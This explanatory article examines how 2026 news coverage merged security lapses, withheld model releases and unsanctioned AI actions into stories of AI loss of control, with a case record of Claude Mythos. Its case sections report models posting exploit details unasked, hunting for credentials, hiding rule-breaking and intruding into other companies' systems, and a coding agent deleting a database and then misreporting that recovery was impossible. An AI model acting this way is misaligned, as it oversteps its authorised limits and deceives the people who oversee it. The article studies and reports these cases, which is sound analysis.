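# How news coverage conflates operational lapses with AI loss of control

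## What counts as a lapse, a withheld release and a loss of control

In 2026, news organisations covered several kinds of trouble at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders got into files and systems that the companies had meant to keep private. Developers withheld new models or released them only to chosen customers. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, did things on real computer systems that nobody had asked for. Reporters often covered these events together, and sometimes as one story of AI slipping out of human control. The differences affect what anyone should do next, because a company can close a public folder in an afternoon, but nobody yet has a reliable way to train a model never to overstep its instructions.

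In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. The headline on The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) ended with the words "so the company won't release it". Two weeks later it emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to the model, and Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) opened with all three matters together: the unauthorised access, a model too dangerous for the public, and an escape during testing. Each had some basis in fact, but the "so" in The Next Web's headline is misleading because it implies that Anthropic withheld the model because of the escape. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that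 the company said it limited access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted to give defenders time to fix theirs. The Next Web's own article gave much the same reason.

### Four kinds of event

An *operational lapse* is a failure by people or an organisation to secure, configure or monitor a system. In April 2026 security researchers found that a packaging error had included the entire source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in a release of the tool, exposing more than 512,000 lines. The error involved no action by a model. Even so, Trent (2026), in the often ironic newsletter piece *Anthropic's Mythos*, presented it as a sign that the company's technology may have "gone off the rails".

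The word "leak" can mean that a model's files got out or only that somebody used the model without permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, used it for unauthorised access. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), is harder to misread.

*Release restraint* is a decision to withhold, delay or limit access to a model, whether the developer makes it freely or a government forces it. The restricted launch of Mythos is an example. Restraint usually reflects a worry about what people could do with a model. It doesn't necessarily imply anything about whether the model follows instructions, since a company could have good reason to withhold one that always does.

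An *unsanctioned model action* is something an AI system does that nobody instructed or authorised. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) gives a small example from Anthropic's own documentation, in which somebody asked the model to end a single evaluation job and it shut down others as well. Whether an action counts depends on the instructions, which news stories often leave out. In the Mythos "escape", the model got out of a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting outside systems. But Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that the testers had told the model to attempt an escape. The escape was therefore sanctioned, but the model's later posting of exploit details on public websites was an unsanctioned action.

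*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Severe examples are still hypothetical, such as an AI system that copies itself onto computers in several countries and keeps running after its developer, and then everyone else, has tried to shut it down. Most discussion of this risk concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a system would need considerable skill to resist people trying to stop it.

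*Misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, often appears in the same articles, but it is a possible cause of events rather than a kind of event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, illustrates it with an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had competently learned the wrong goal, without malice or awareness.

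Misalignment, vague instructions or an ordinary malfunction can all lead a model to take unsanctioned actions, so a reporter who has confirmed such an action has not yet established its cause.

### How bad a loss of control has to be

Researchers and officials use "loss of control" for events of very different scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has one of the strictest definitions, covering scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It explicitly distinguishes these scenarios from unwanted behaviour by present-day systems. Such a scenario would require AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on responding to such emergencies, adopts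 the same wording because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different urgency from other risks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control much more broadly, as risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, applied this wording and the Safety Report's to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database (the live data the business runs on) despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The case counts as loss of control under the European wording, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the Safety Report's, since people regained control easily. They used the report's 2025 edition, which included the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", but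 the case does not count under the 2026 text either. They add that one could argue that even a model cheating on a test qualifies under the European wording.

Under that reading, losing any one ability is enough, but the text is ambiguous on this point. If people had to lose all of them, so that they could neither direct the model nor shut it down, most of the small cases would no longer count.

A more recent definition is loose in the same way. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so his name is on both the strict definition from February and this broad one. The publication was prompted by the summer's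 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel's definition would have allowed it to call the intrusion a loss of control, but its page for the full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes the incident as a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control. The brief does not estimate how likely the severe kind is.

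The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, takes a different approach by grading the warning signs. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control fairly strictly, as a hypothetical state in which a system strays so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The paper then borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. It lists seven worrying behaviours, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grades them into levels according to where and how often observers see them.

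| Level | What observers have seen |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more of the behaviours together; signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
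| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

"Level 2" on this scale means a medium level of warning that a loss of control might come, not a mild loss of control. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put that summer's incidents at Level 2, because the agents had reached real systems and the cases pointed to the same behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources. Applying the scale takes some judgement. In one of those cases the institute found three of the seven behaviours at once, which is one of the signs of Level 4. But the other signs include widespread incidents and measurable harm, and the testers in that case had reported no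 evidence of harm.

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to a contained test. Suppose a model in a sandbox switches off a simulated monitoring program, as researchers have seen models do in laboratory settings, and the engineers notice within minutes and end the run. Under the European wording, as Stix and colleagues read it, this is a loss of control because the engineers could not reliably direct the model. Under the Safety Report's definition it is not, because regaining control took minutes. IST's definition also excludes it, but it is a Level 1 warning sign on IST's scale. Whether a journalist would be right to call this test a "loss of control" therefore depends on a definition that most readers will never see.

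Other fields add to the confusion by using "loss of control" differently. Stix and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to people's personal data, and in aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. A security reporter could therefore use the phrase correctly about an ordinary data breach that involved no AI system. Stix and colleagues worry that loose use of the term will produce "crying wolf" situations and leave people sceptical of the real threat, so they propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapt from an American government risk assessment, and would include the wiped database. "Bounded" loss of control is worse and is difficult, but still possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is reserved for outcomes that are maximally severe and permanent, such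 as human extinction.

### Conflation and understatement

*Conflation* means reporting two or more of the four kinds of event as one, or asserting a causal link between them that the record does not support. It often comes from a small word, such as "so" in the headline about Mythos. "After" has a similar effect in ForkLog's *Anthropic Restricts Public Access to AI Model Mythos After "Laboratory Escape"* (2026), because most people will read it as giving a cause, although it literally refers to timing.

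An article can name two kinds of event without conflating them, because a single event can be both. The UN panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices in the Hugging Face case, and also that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The overlap is plainer in another of the summer's cases, in which somebody misconfigured a test so that it stayed connected to the internet, and an Anthropic model inside it got into real organisations' systems. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts that the model described one step as "not okay" in its written reasoning, then concluded that the setting was staged and carried on. The open connection was a lapse, but the model's use of it was a separate matter, and an accurate report has to include both.

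The opposite error is *understatement*, reporting an unsanctioned model action as only an operational lapse. This is tempting because the lapse is usually real, familiar and easy to fix. The UN panel called the cybersecurity reading "the default interpretation" of the Hugging Face intrusion but considered the concern about training more serious. Fixing one security flaw does not establish what a model would do if it found another. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

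Both errors seem to have been common. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in August that analysis of the incidents had been "either very alarmist" or had badly downgraded their severity, but it gave no count of either.

### Three questions to ask of a story

A reader can sort most stories with three questions:

- Did people fail to secure something?
- Did someone choose to limit access?
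- Did the model do what nobody asked?

The answers are independent, so all of them can be yes for the same story. "Nobody outside the company knows" is also a fair answer, and often the right one for the question about the model. In August the institute was still asking what the instructions in the summer's tests were, because without them it is hard to tell whether the behavior came from the model itself or from limits that people had specified badly.

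The next step, which catches most conflation, is to find every word that connects one event to another ("so", "after", "because", "forced") and check whether the record contains that connection. Loss of control is not on the list because whether it occurred depends so much on the definition. It is more useful to ask whether people could regain control, and what they had to do or lose to regain it.

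The headline "Rogue AI breaks loose after leak, forcing Larkfield to lock it away" is invented, as are the company and the events behind it. On 3 March an employee left draft marketing papers in a public folder, where strangers read them. On 10 March Larkfield announced that only banks could use its new model, because the model was too good at writing scam messages. The directors' minutes show they had decided this in January. With the announcement, Larkfield published a report on a test in which engineers asked the model to tidy a practice database inside a sandbox. The model also deleted an activity log that they had told it to leave alone. One of the engineers noticed within the hour and restored the log from a backup.

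People failed to secure the folder, someone chose to limit access, and the model deleted the log without being asked. Because all three events happened, it would be hard to call the headline a fabrication, but it connects them wrongly. "After leak" suggests that the leak let the model out, but the folder held marketing papers. "Breaks loose" is false, since the model never left the sandbox. "Forcing" is wrong because the directors made their decision in January, before anyone had left anything in a public folder, and for a reason that had to do with scams. The deleted log would count as loss of control on the broad reading of the European wording, but not under the Safety Report's wording. On IST's scale it is a Level 1 sign at most.

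A headline about the same week could also understate what happened. "Larkfield tightens storage after data mishaps" would group the deleted log with the public folder, as if both were an employee's mistake, and readers would not learn that the model had gone against an instruction.

How an event should be classified depends on the record, not on how alarming the headline sounds. If the minutes showed that the directors had discussed the deleted log in January and given it as a second reason for limiting access, a reporter could fairly write that the model's behaviour had contributed to the decision, though "forcing" would still be too strong. The leak would still be unrelated to the decision or the model's behaviour. If the folder had held the model's own files instead of marketing papers, the lapse would have been far more serious, but an employee would still have caused it.

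## Why coverage might merge them: theories of framing and risk amplification

Journalists were combining separate events into single stories long before any of those events involved AI companies, and two bodies of research help explain how. Researchers who study the *social amplification of risk* trace how news of a hazard passes between institutions and groups, and why some small events have very large consequences. Those who study *framing* examine what a writer selected and stressed, and what readers are likely to conclude from it. Both bodies of research give reasons to expect conflation, but they can also explain understatement.

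### From a signal to its ripples

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor cause strong public concern and heavy economic losses. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening a signal and weakening it. Researchers usually call the weakening *attenuation*.

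The process begins with a risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. Most people don't experience the event themselves, so they depend on messages about it, called signals. A message can contain facts (a factory emits so many milligrams a day), inferences (the emission threatens health), value judgements (it exceeds the allowable level) and symbols that call up an image, such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or deleting symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message. The Mythos coverage included the fact that the model got out of its sandbox. ForkLog's phrase "laboratory escape" added a symbol, because most people know the phrase from stories about viruses.

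Signals about a hazard pass through "stations", which include the scientists who assess it, the company or agency that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, and friends and colleagues. People at a station pass on only a fraction of what reaches them. They interpret it, often with mental shortcuts, attach values to it, and check their interpretation against that of their peers. Then they decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it. A journalist also writes a new message and sends it on, so the signal can change both when the journalist interprets it and when they write about it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk.

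Filtering can start before any reporter is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol also exposed people to the chemical, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about them. According to Kasperson and colleagues, politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air. An AI developer has a similar influence over what others discuss when it decides which test results to publish.

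Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can increase alarm: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its terms bring to mind. A large volume of reports can increase alarm whether or not they are accurate, and it is unclear whether reassuring statements cancel out frightening ones. Public disputes between experts tend to make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard.

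In the framework's analogy, the responses then spread like ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, reaching the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, then the rest of the industry, and sometimes other industries with similar problems. These responses include lost sales, political pressure, new regulation, higher insurance costs and damaged trust. For example, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%.

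The cheese is one example, but Rooke (2020), in *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, found little research that substantiates the link between amplified coverage and its wider consequences. He attributed the gap to most researchers having focused on testing individual parts of the framework.

### What an event seems to foretell

The size of an event's wider effects depends partly on what people think the event means for the future. Kasperson and colleagues call this its *signal value*, an idea from a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who was one of the group. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people feel they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause much more if people take it to mean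 that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse may follow.

The standard example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radiation it released was likely to kill nobody. During the accident, however, there were reports that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Regulators imposed stricter rules, reactors around the world ran less, and public opposition to nuclear power grew. The accident may even have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Operators also shut reactors down and restarted them more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor, so the reaction to the accident may have added to the physical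 danger.

The public may still have reacted reasonably, because an accident with no deaths can be good evidence that a system is less safe than its operators believed. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without doing damage deserves attention as evidence about later agents.

Signal value can also mislead, because very different events can suggest the same thing. Kasperson and colleagues paired several kinds of event with the message people might take from each. News that chemicals have spread beyond a hazardous waste site, for example, suggests that "the risk managers are not in control". A leak of source code from an AI company could suggest the same, and in a limited sense it would be true, since the company failed to control its files. But somebody who has been reading about AI "loss of control" could easily conclude that the company can't control its models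 either, which the leak gives no evidence for.

### What a frame includes and leaves out

The amplification framework has much more to say about how news travels than about how a particular sentence joins two events. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives a more precise account of the sentence. To frame something, in his definition, is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, which means more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do four things:

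- define a problem
- identify its cause
- make a moral judgement
- suggest a remedy

A frame need not do all four, but one sentence can do several. The Next Web's headline about Mythos defined a problem (an AI escaped its sandbox) and presented the company's decision not to release the model as the remedy. "Escaped" also hints at a moral judgement, because it suggests the model broke a rule. The headline didn't mention that testers had told the model to attempt an escape. Including this would have changed all three. Entman considers such omissions as important as what a frame includes, since readers can hardly weigh an explanation they have never seen.

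He illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Kahneman and Tversky described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under that option, only 22% chose it.

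News readers encounter frames in a less artificial setting, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anyone, because people bring their own beliefs to what they read. Somebody with strong views on civil liberties might oppose compulsory AIDS testing even if a pollster presents it purely as a matter of public health. So a researcher who counts frames in AI stories learns what journalists wrote, but would need other evidence to find out what readers came to believe.

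Facts further down an article may not correct a misleading frame. Entman distinguishes between scattering opposing facts through a story and offering a second interpretation that readers will notice just as easily. He thinks journalists can follow the usual rules of objectivity and still do only the first. The Next Web, for instance, gave Anthropic's stated reason in the article but not in the headline. Rooke cites earlier research suggesting that this is common, with sensational elements appearing more often in headlines and writers trying to balance alarm with reassurance in the body of the story.

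Frames also affect whom people hold responsible. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared *episodic* news stories, which focus on particular people or incidents, with *thematic* ones, which give background and treat an issue as a collective problem. Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment, in which people tended to hold societal factors responsible after thematic coverage, such as failed government programmes or economic conditions. When coverage of poverty focused on particular poor people, viewers were more likely to blame the poor themselves. Iyengar (1996) argues in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television relies so heavily on episodic stories that it obscures the connection between national problems and what political leaders do or fail to do.

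Most stories about AI incidents are episodic, since they concern one model, one company and one week's events. A thematic story might cover how companies train agents in general, or who checks their test environments. If Iyengar's finding carries over, episodic coverage should lead people to blame somebody within the episode. But Iyengar's book *Is Anyone Responsible?* deals with crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, where only people or institutions could be blamed. Readers of an AI story could also blame the model. The theory does not predict whether they would blame the model, the engineer who set up the test or the company's chief executive.

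### How one event changes the value of the next

Framing can explain how a writer joins two events, but not why the smaller one was in the news at all. In 1995 the German communication researchers Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier published a study of *key events*, highly visible events that temporarily change what editors consider newsworthy. They used events such as earthquakes and major traffic accidents. Vasterman (2018) explains in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* that this choice was important because such events happen regardless of the coverage and researchers can count them independently. After a key event, the media reported similar events much more than before, out of proportion to how often they happened. They also published more related material, such as debates and statements from interest groups.

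This can mislead people even if every story is accurate. In his preface to Vasterman's book, Kepplinger points out that audiences find it very hard to tell a rise in reports from a rise in incidents. He adds that politicians often rely on the media for guidance too.

An older study by the sociologist Mark Fishman describes something closer to conflation. As Vasterman recounts it, a television reporter took three small crime stories that would probably never have made the news separately and presented them together as a rise in crimes against the elderly. Other reporters then looked for stories that fitted the theme, and each one they found made the next seem more newsworthy. In such a wave, the number of stories can rise sharply while the number of crimes stays the same or falls. "AI companies are losing control" would work the same way as a theme, because it is broad enough to cover a leaked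 file, a withheld model and a disobedient agent.

The 1995 test would be difficult to repeat on AI incidents because nobody can count them as independently as earthquakes, and definitions of "loss of control" differ on which ones to include. Vasterman describes the same difficulty with social problems such as child abuse, where a key event makes victims and institutions more willing to report cases and may change the definition of the problem. An AI company that has just seen a rival criticized over an intrusion may search its own records and disclose something it would otherwise have missed. The coverage would then have caused part of the rise in reports, though the incidents would be real.

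### Too loud compared with what?

The amplification framework attracted criticism as soon as it appeared. The most serious objection is that "amplified" seems to presume a correct level of concern that the media have departed from. *It was like the Titanic*, a risk researcher's essay on the James Hutton Institute's blog, credits this objection to the sociologist Arie Rip, who asked in 1988 whether the framework described miscalculations or made value judgements. The framework has no scale for measuring either. A researcher can count how often people wrote "Zika" on Twitter during an outbreak of the virus, but can't tell from the count how many mentions would have been too many.

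The essay takes its title from cruise passengers whose ship got into trouble in a storm off Norway and who compared the experience to the Titanic. They were not making an error about probability, even though the cruise company could fairly point out that serious accidents are rare. The essay's author worries that calling a risk "amplified" stigmatises people's concerns and favours the institutions whose experts calculated the risk. An AI company might likewise dismiss criticism as media amplification, although nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is.

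The essay credits a related complaint about the framework's metaphors to Rayner (1988), in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*. An amplifier makes a signal louder, whereas ripples in a pond suggest that the event has further consequences, and it is often unclear which one a researcher means. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of work on risk and culture, also expresses doubt that the framework can combine the technical and social approaches to risk as intended.

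Kasperson and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that there is "no such thing" as true risk on one side and socially distorted risk on the other. They argued that a strong public reaction can even correct an expert assessment that was too narrow, as at Three Mile Island, where an analyst who counted only deaths would have missed most of the cost. This reply is only partly convincing. They set out to explain why people react strongly to risks that experts consider minor, so they were still using the experts' estimate as the benchmark. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) restated the idea with the same benchmark.

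Vasterman avoids the objection by studying how a wave of news reinforces itself instead of asking whether coverage is disproportionate, but this approach can't show whether the coverage misled anyone. Kepplinger and Habermeier do compare coverage with reality, but their approach only works for events that somebody can count independently. The version of the Hutton essay published as Sceptical Scot's *It was like the Titanic* (2019) concludes that the framework can still offer insights to people who know its limits.

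The objection is much weaker against a charge of conflation than against a charge of exaggeration. Anthropic gave its reason for withholding Mythos, so anyone can check whether it did so because of the escape without knowing the true probability of an AI catastrophe. But the objection applies in full to anyone who also claims that the coverage made people *too* worried.

### When a real hazard gets little attention

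Kasperson and colleagues' examples of attenuation are well-documented risks that drew relatively little public interest, including indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are carcinogens found in peanut butter. Some attenuation is necessary, because people could not cope if they responded fully to every risk they met in a day. It becomes dangerous when it stops them from taking precautions they need.

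Signal value helps explain why this might happen to an AI incident. If a reporter attributes an agent's intrusion to a misconfigured test, the event seems a familiar kind of mishap, like the train crash, and no longer suggests that something new has gone wrong. This may be partly why the cybersecurity reading of the Hugging Face intrusion became, in the UN panel's words, the default one.

Understatement differs slightly from attenuation because it concerns what kind of event people think took place, rather than how strongly they respond to it. An intrusion could be on every front page for a week and still be understated if all the stories treated it purely as a security failure.

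Attenuation is also much easier to recognise in hindsight. The Hutton essay gives the example of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats that burned in 2017. People agreed only after the disaster that the risk had gone unnoticed. It also argues that attenuation undermines the framework's central metaphor. If amplifying a risk makes it riskier, attenuating it should make it safer, but people who ignore a fire hazard are in more danger.

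### Three predictions that could fail

Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. This is a weakness, because a framework that allows for both strengthening and weakening can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Combined with the work on frames and key events, though, it suggests three testable claims about AI coverage.

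**Reporters will tie later minor events to the first dramatic one.** After the Mythos escape, for example, a misplaced file at an AI company should be more likely to make the news, and the story should be more likely to mention the escape. A fair test would compare coverage of similar lapses before and after the escape. It would count against the prediction if the later lapses received no more coverage, if coverage rose only as fast as the number of lapses, or if reporters mentioned the escape only when documented evidence connected it to the new event.

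**As journalists retell a story, its causes will narrow to one agent.** An AI incident often has several causes, such as vague instructions, an open internet connection, a flaw in training and a lack of monitoring. Frames leave things out, and episodic stories favour causes within the episode. Rooke, drawing on earlier research, adds that blame can amplify a risk only if newspapers put a human actor, often a powerful one, at the centre of the story. This would suggest an executive, but a model that takes actions and writes out its reasoning could also fill the role. Blaming only the model would leave out the company's lapse, while blaming only an engineer would understate the model's part. Later stories would count against this prediction if they kept as many causes as the first detailed account, or if they named one cause because investigators had found only one.

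**The effects will spread to issues that the event did not involve.** Three Mile Island may have made people more worried about genetic engineering, and a source code leak might similarly make them more afraid that AI will escape human control. The prediction would fail if responses dealt mostly with the event itself, such as better storage after a leak. It would also fail if the wider effects began before the event, or if the event provided real evidence about the wider issue. This is the hardest of the three predictions to test, because many things influence opinion about AI at once, and polls taken before and after a leak cannot separate their effects. Similarly, a legislator who cites a leak when calling for laws against loss of control may have given much the same speech a year earlier.

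## Case reports: Claude Mythos and its precedents

Journalists wrote about AI slipping out of control well before Mythos, sometimes with very little evidence. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over how to share out objects such as books, hats and balls. The training didn't reward the bots for using normal English, so when two of them practised against each other, their messages drifted into repetitive phrases that people could barely follow. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with humans, so they changed the training to keep the language readable. Headline writers made this routine change sound frightening by reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. The Next Web wrote in 2019 that Facebook never had an AI so dangerous that it needed to be shut down for this.

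The GPT-2 case, in February 2019, involved only release restraint. OpenAI had built a program that could continue a piece of text, but it released only a much smaller version because it worried that people could use large language models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment that it would discuss again in six months. Headlines described an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI later explained that it hadn't known the model to be dangerous and just wasn't sure that it was safe. The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI for sending journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems in general, "two entirely different stories". Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded a largely negative reaction from language researchers, some of whom thought OpenAI was only after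 publicity. OpenAI published the full model that November.

The third precedent did involve an unsanctioned action by a model. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the production database, although he had told it to change nothing. (Stix and colleagues used this case to compare definitions of loss of control.) The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin did. Some headlines described the agent as "going rogue", and others quoted its statement that it had panicked, which is the kind of text a language model produces when asked to explain itself. But Replit had also let the agent work directly on live data, and it separated test databases from live ones only after the deletion. Readers who saw only the headlines would have missed this operational lapse.

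### The Mythos record, March to July 2026

The Mythos coverage shared features with all these cases. Readers can check most of it because Anthropic published a good deal about what happened, but much of the record is therefore the company's own account.

| Date | Event | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Fortune reports that Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public | Operational lapse |
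| 31 March | Anthropic accidentally publishes the source code of Claude Code | Operational lapse |
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Release restraint, by the developer |
| 7 April (date of disclosure) | A test version gets out of a sandbox as instructed, then posts details that nobody asked it to post | Unsanctioned model action (the posting) |
| 21 April | Bloomberg reports that outsiders have been using Mythos Preview | Operational lapse |
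| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic switches off two newer models because of a US government order | Release restraint, forced by a government |

The first lapse came from a default setting in the software Anthropic used to publish its website. The software made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private, and many files were never marked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the company blamed human error and said the problem was "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools". Nolan had good reason to ask whether AI was involved, since other technology companies had recently had trouble with AI-written code and Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own programming.

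One of the files was a draft blog post about Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described a cautious launch, starting with a small group of organisations. Anthropic expected models like this one to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them, and wanted to give defenders a head start. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic therefore had both its plan to limit access and its reason for doing so at least 12 days before it announced them.

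Five days after the first leak, a packaging error exposed Claude Code's source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, judged this potentially more damaging than the first leak because competitors could study how the tool works. The leak didn't include the model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to run a copy of it. An outside researcher thought an employee had bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. The company had made a similar mistake with the same tool in February 2025, long before anyone outside the company had heard of Mythos.

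On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations could use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The same day Anthropic published a *system card*, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests, which is the source of the sandbox episode.

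Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and sent the message. Then, unasked, it posted details of what it had done on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic added in a footnote that this was not a full escape from containment, because the sandbox was separate from the machine running the model and the model had not shown that it could reach its own weights or any internal system.

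It isn't quite clear how much of this Anthropic regarded as unsanctioned. The company wrote that after succeeding, the model took "additional, more concerning actions". The first one it listed was gaining broad internet access, which the model seems to have needed to send the message it had been told to send. *Incident 1613* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, avoids the problem by counting only the posting. Its editor explicitly excluded the instructed escape and the requested email.

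Besides the sandbox episode, Anthropic reported that earlier versions had searched for passwords and other credentials they weren't meant to have, published an employee's work against that person's wishes, and in a few cases tried to hide that they had broken a rule. Some of this happened while staff were using the model for ordinary work. Anthropic reported attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, and found no clear case in the final version.

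News of the unauthorised access came out on 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had been using Mythos Preview since the day of its announcement, with help from a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They had apparently not used it for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence that the access went beyond one vendor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to let an outsider in. The model played no part in the unauthorised access in either account.

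The June withdrawal involved different models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding, and the company later said that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The dispute was over what people could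 get a model to do, and nobody alleged that Fable 5 had acted on its own.

### Real headlines beside this record

Many headlines were accurate. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) attributes the leak to the company and doesn't mention any danger from a model. Fortune's headline on the same leak added that it came "just days after" the company had accidentally revealed Mythos. The two events it links were both mistakes by people at Anthropic, so a reader would be right to conclude that the company had been careless with its files.

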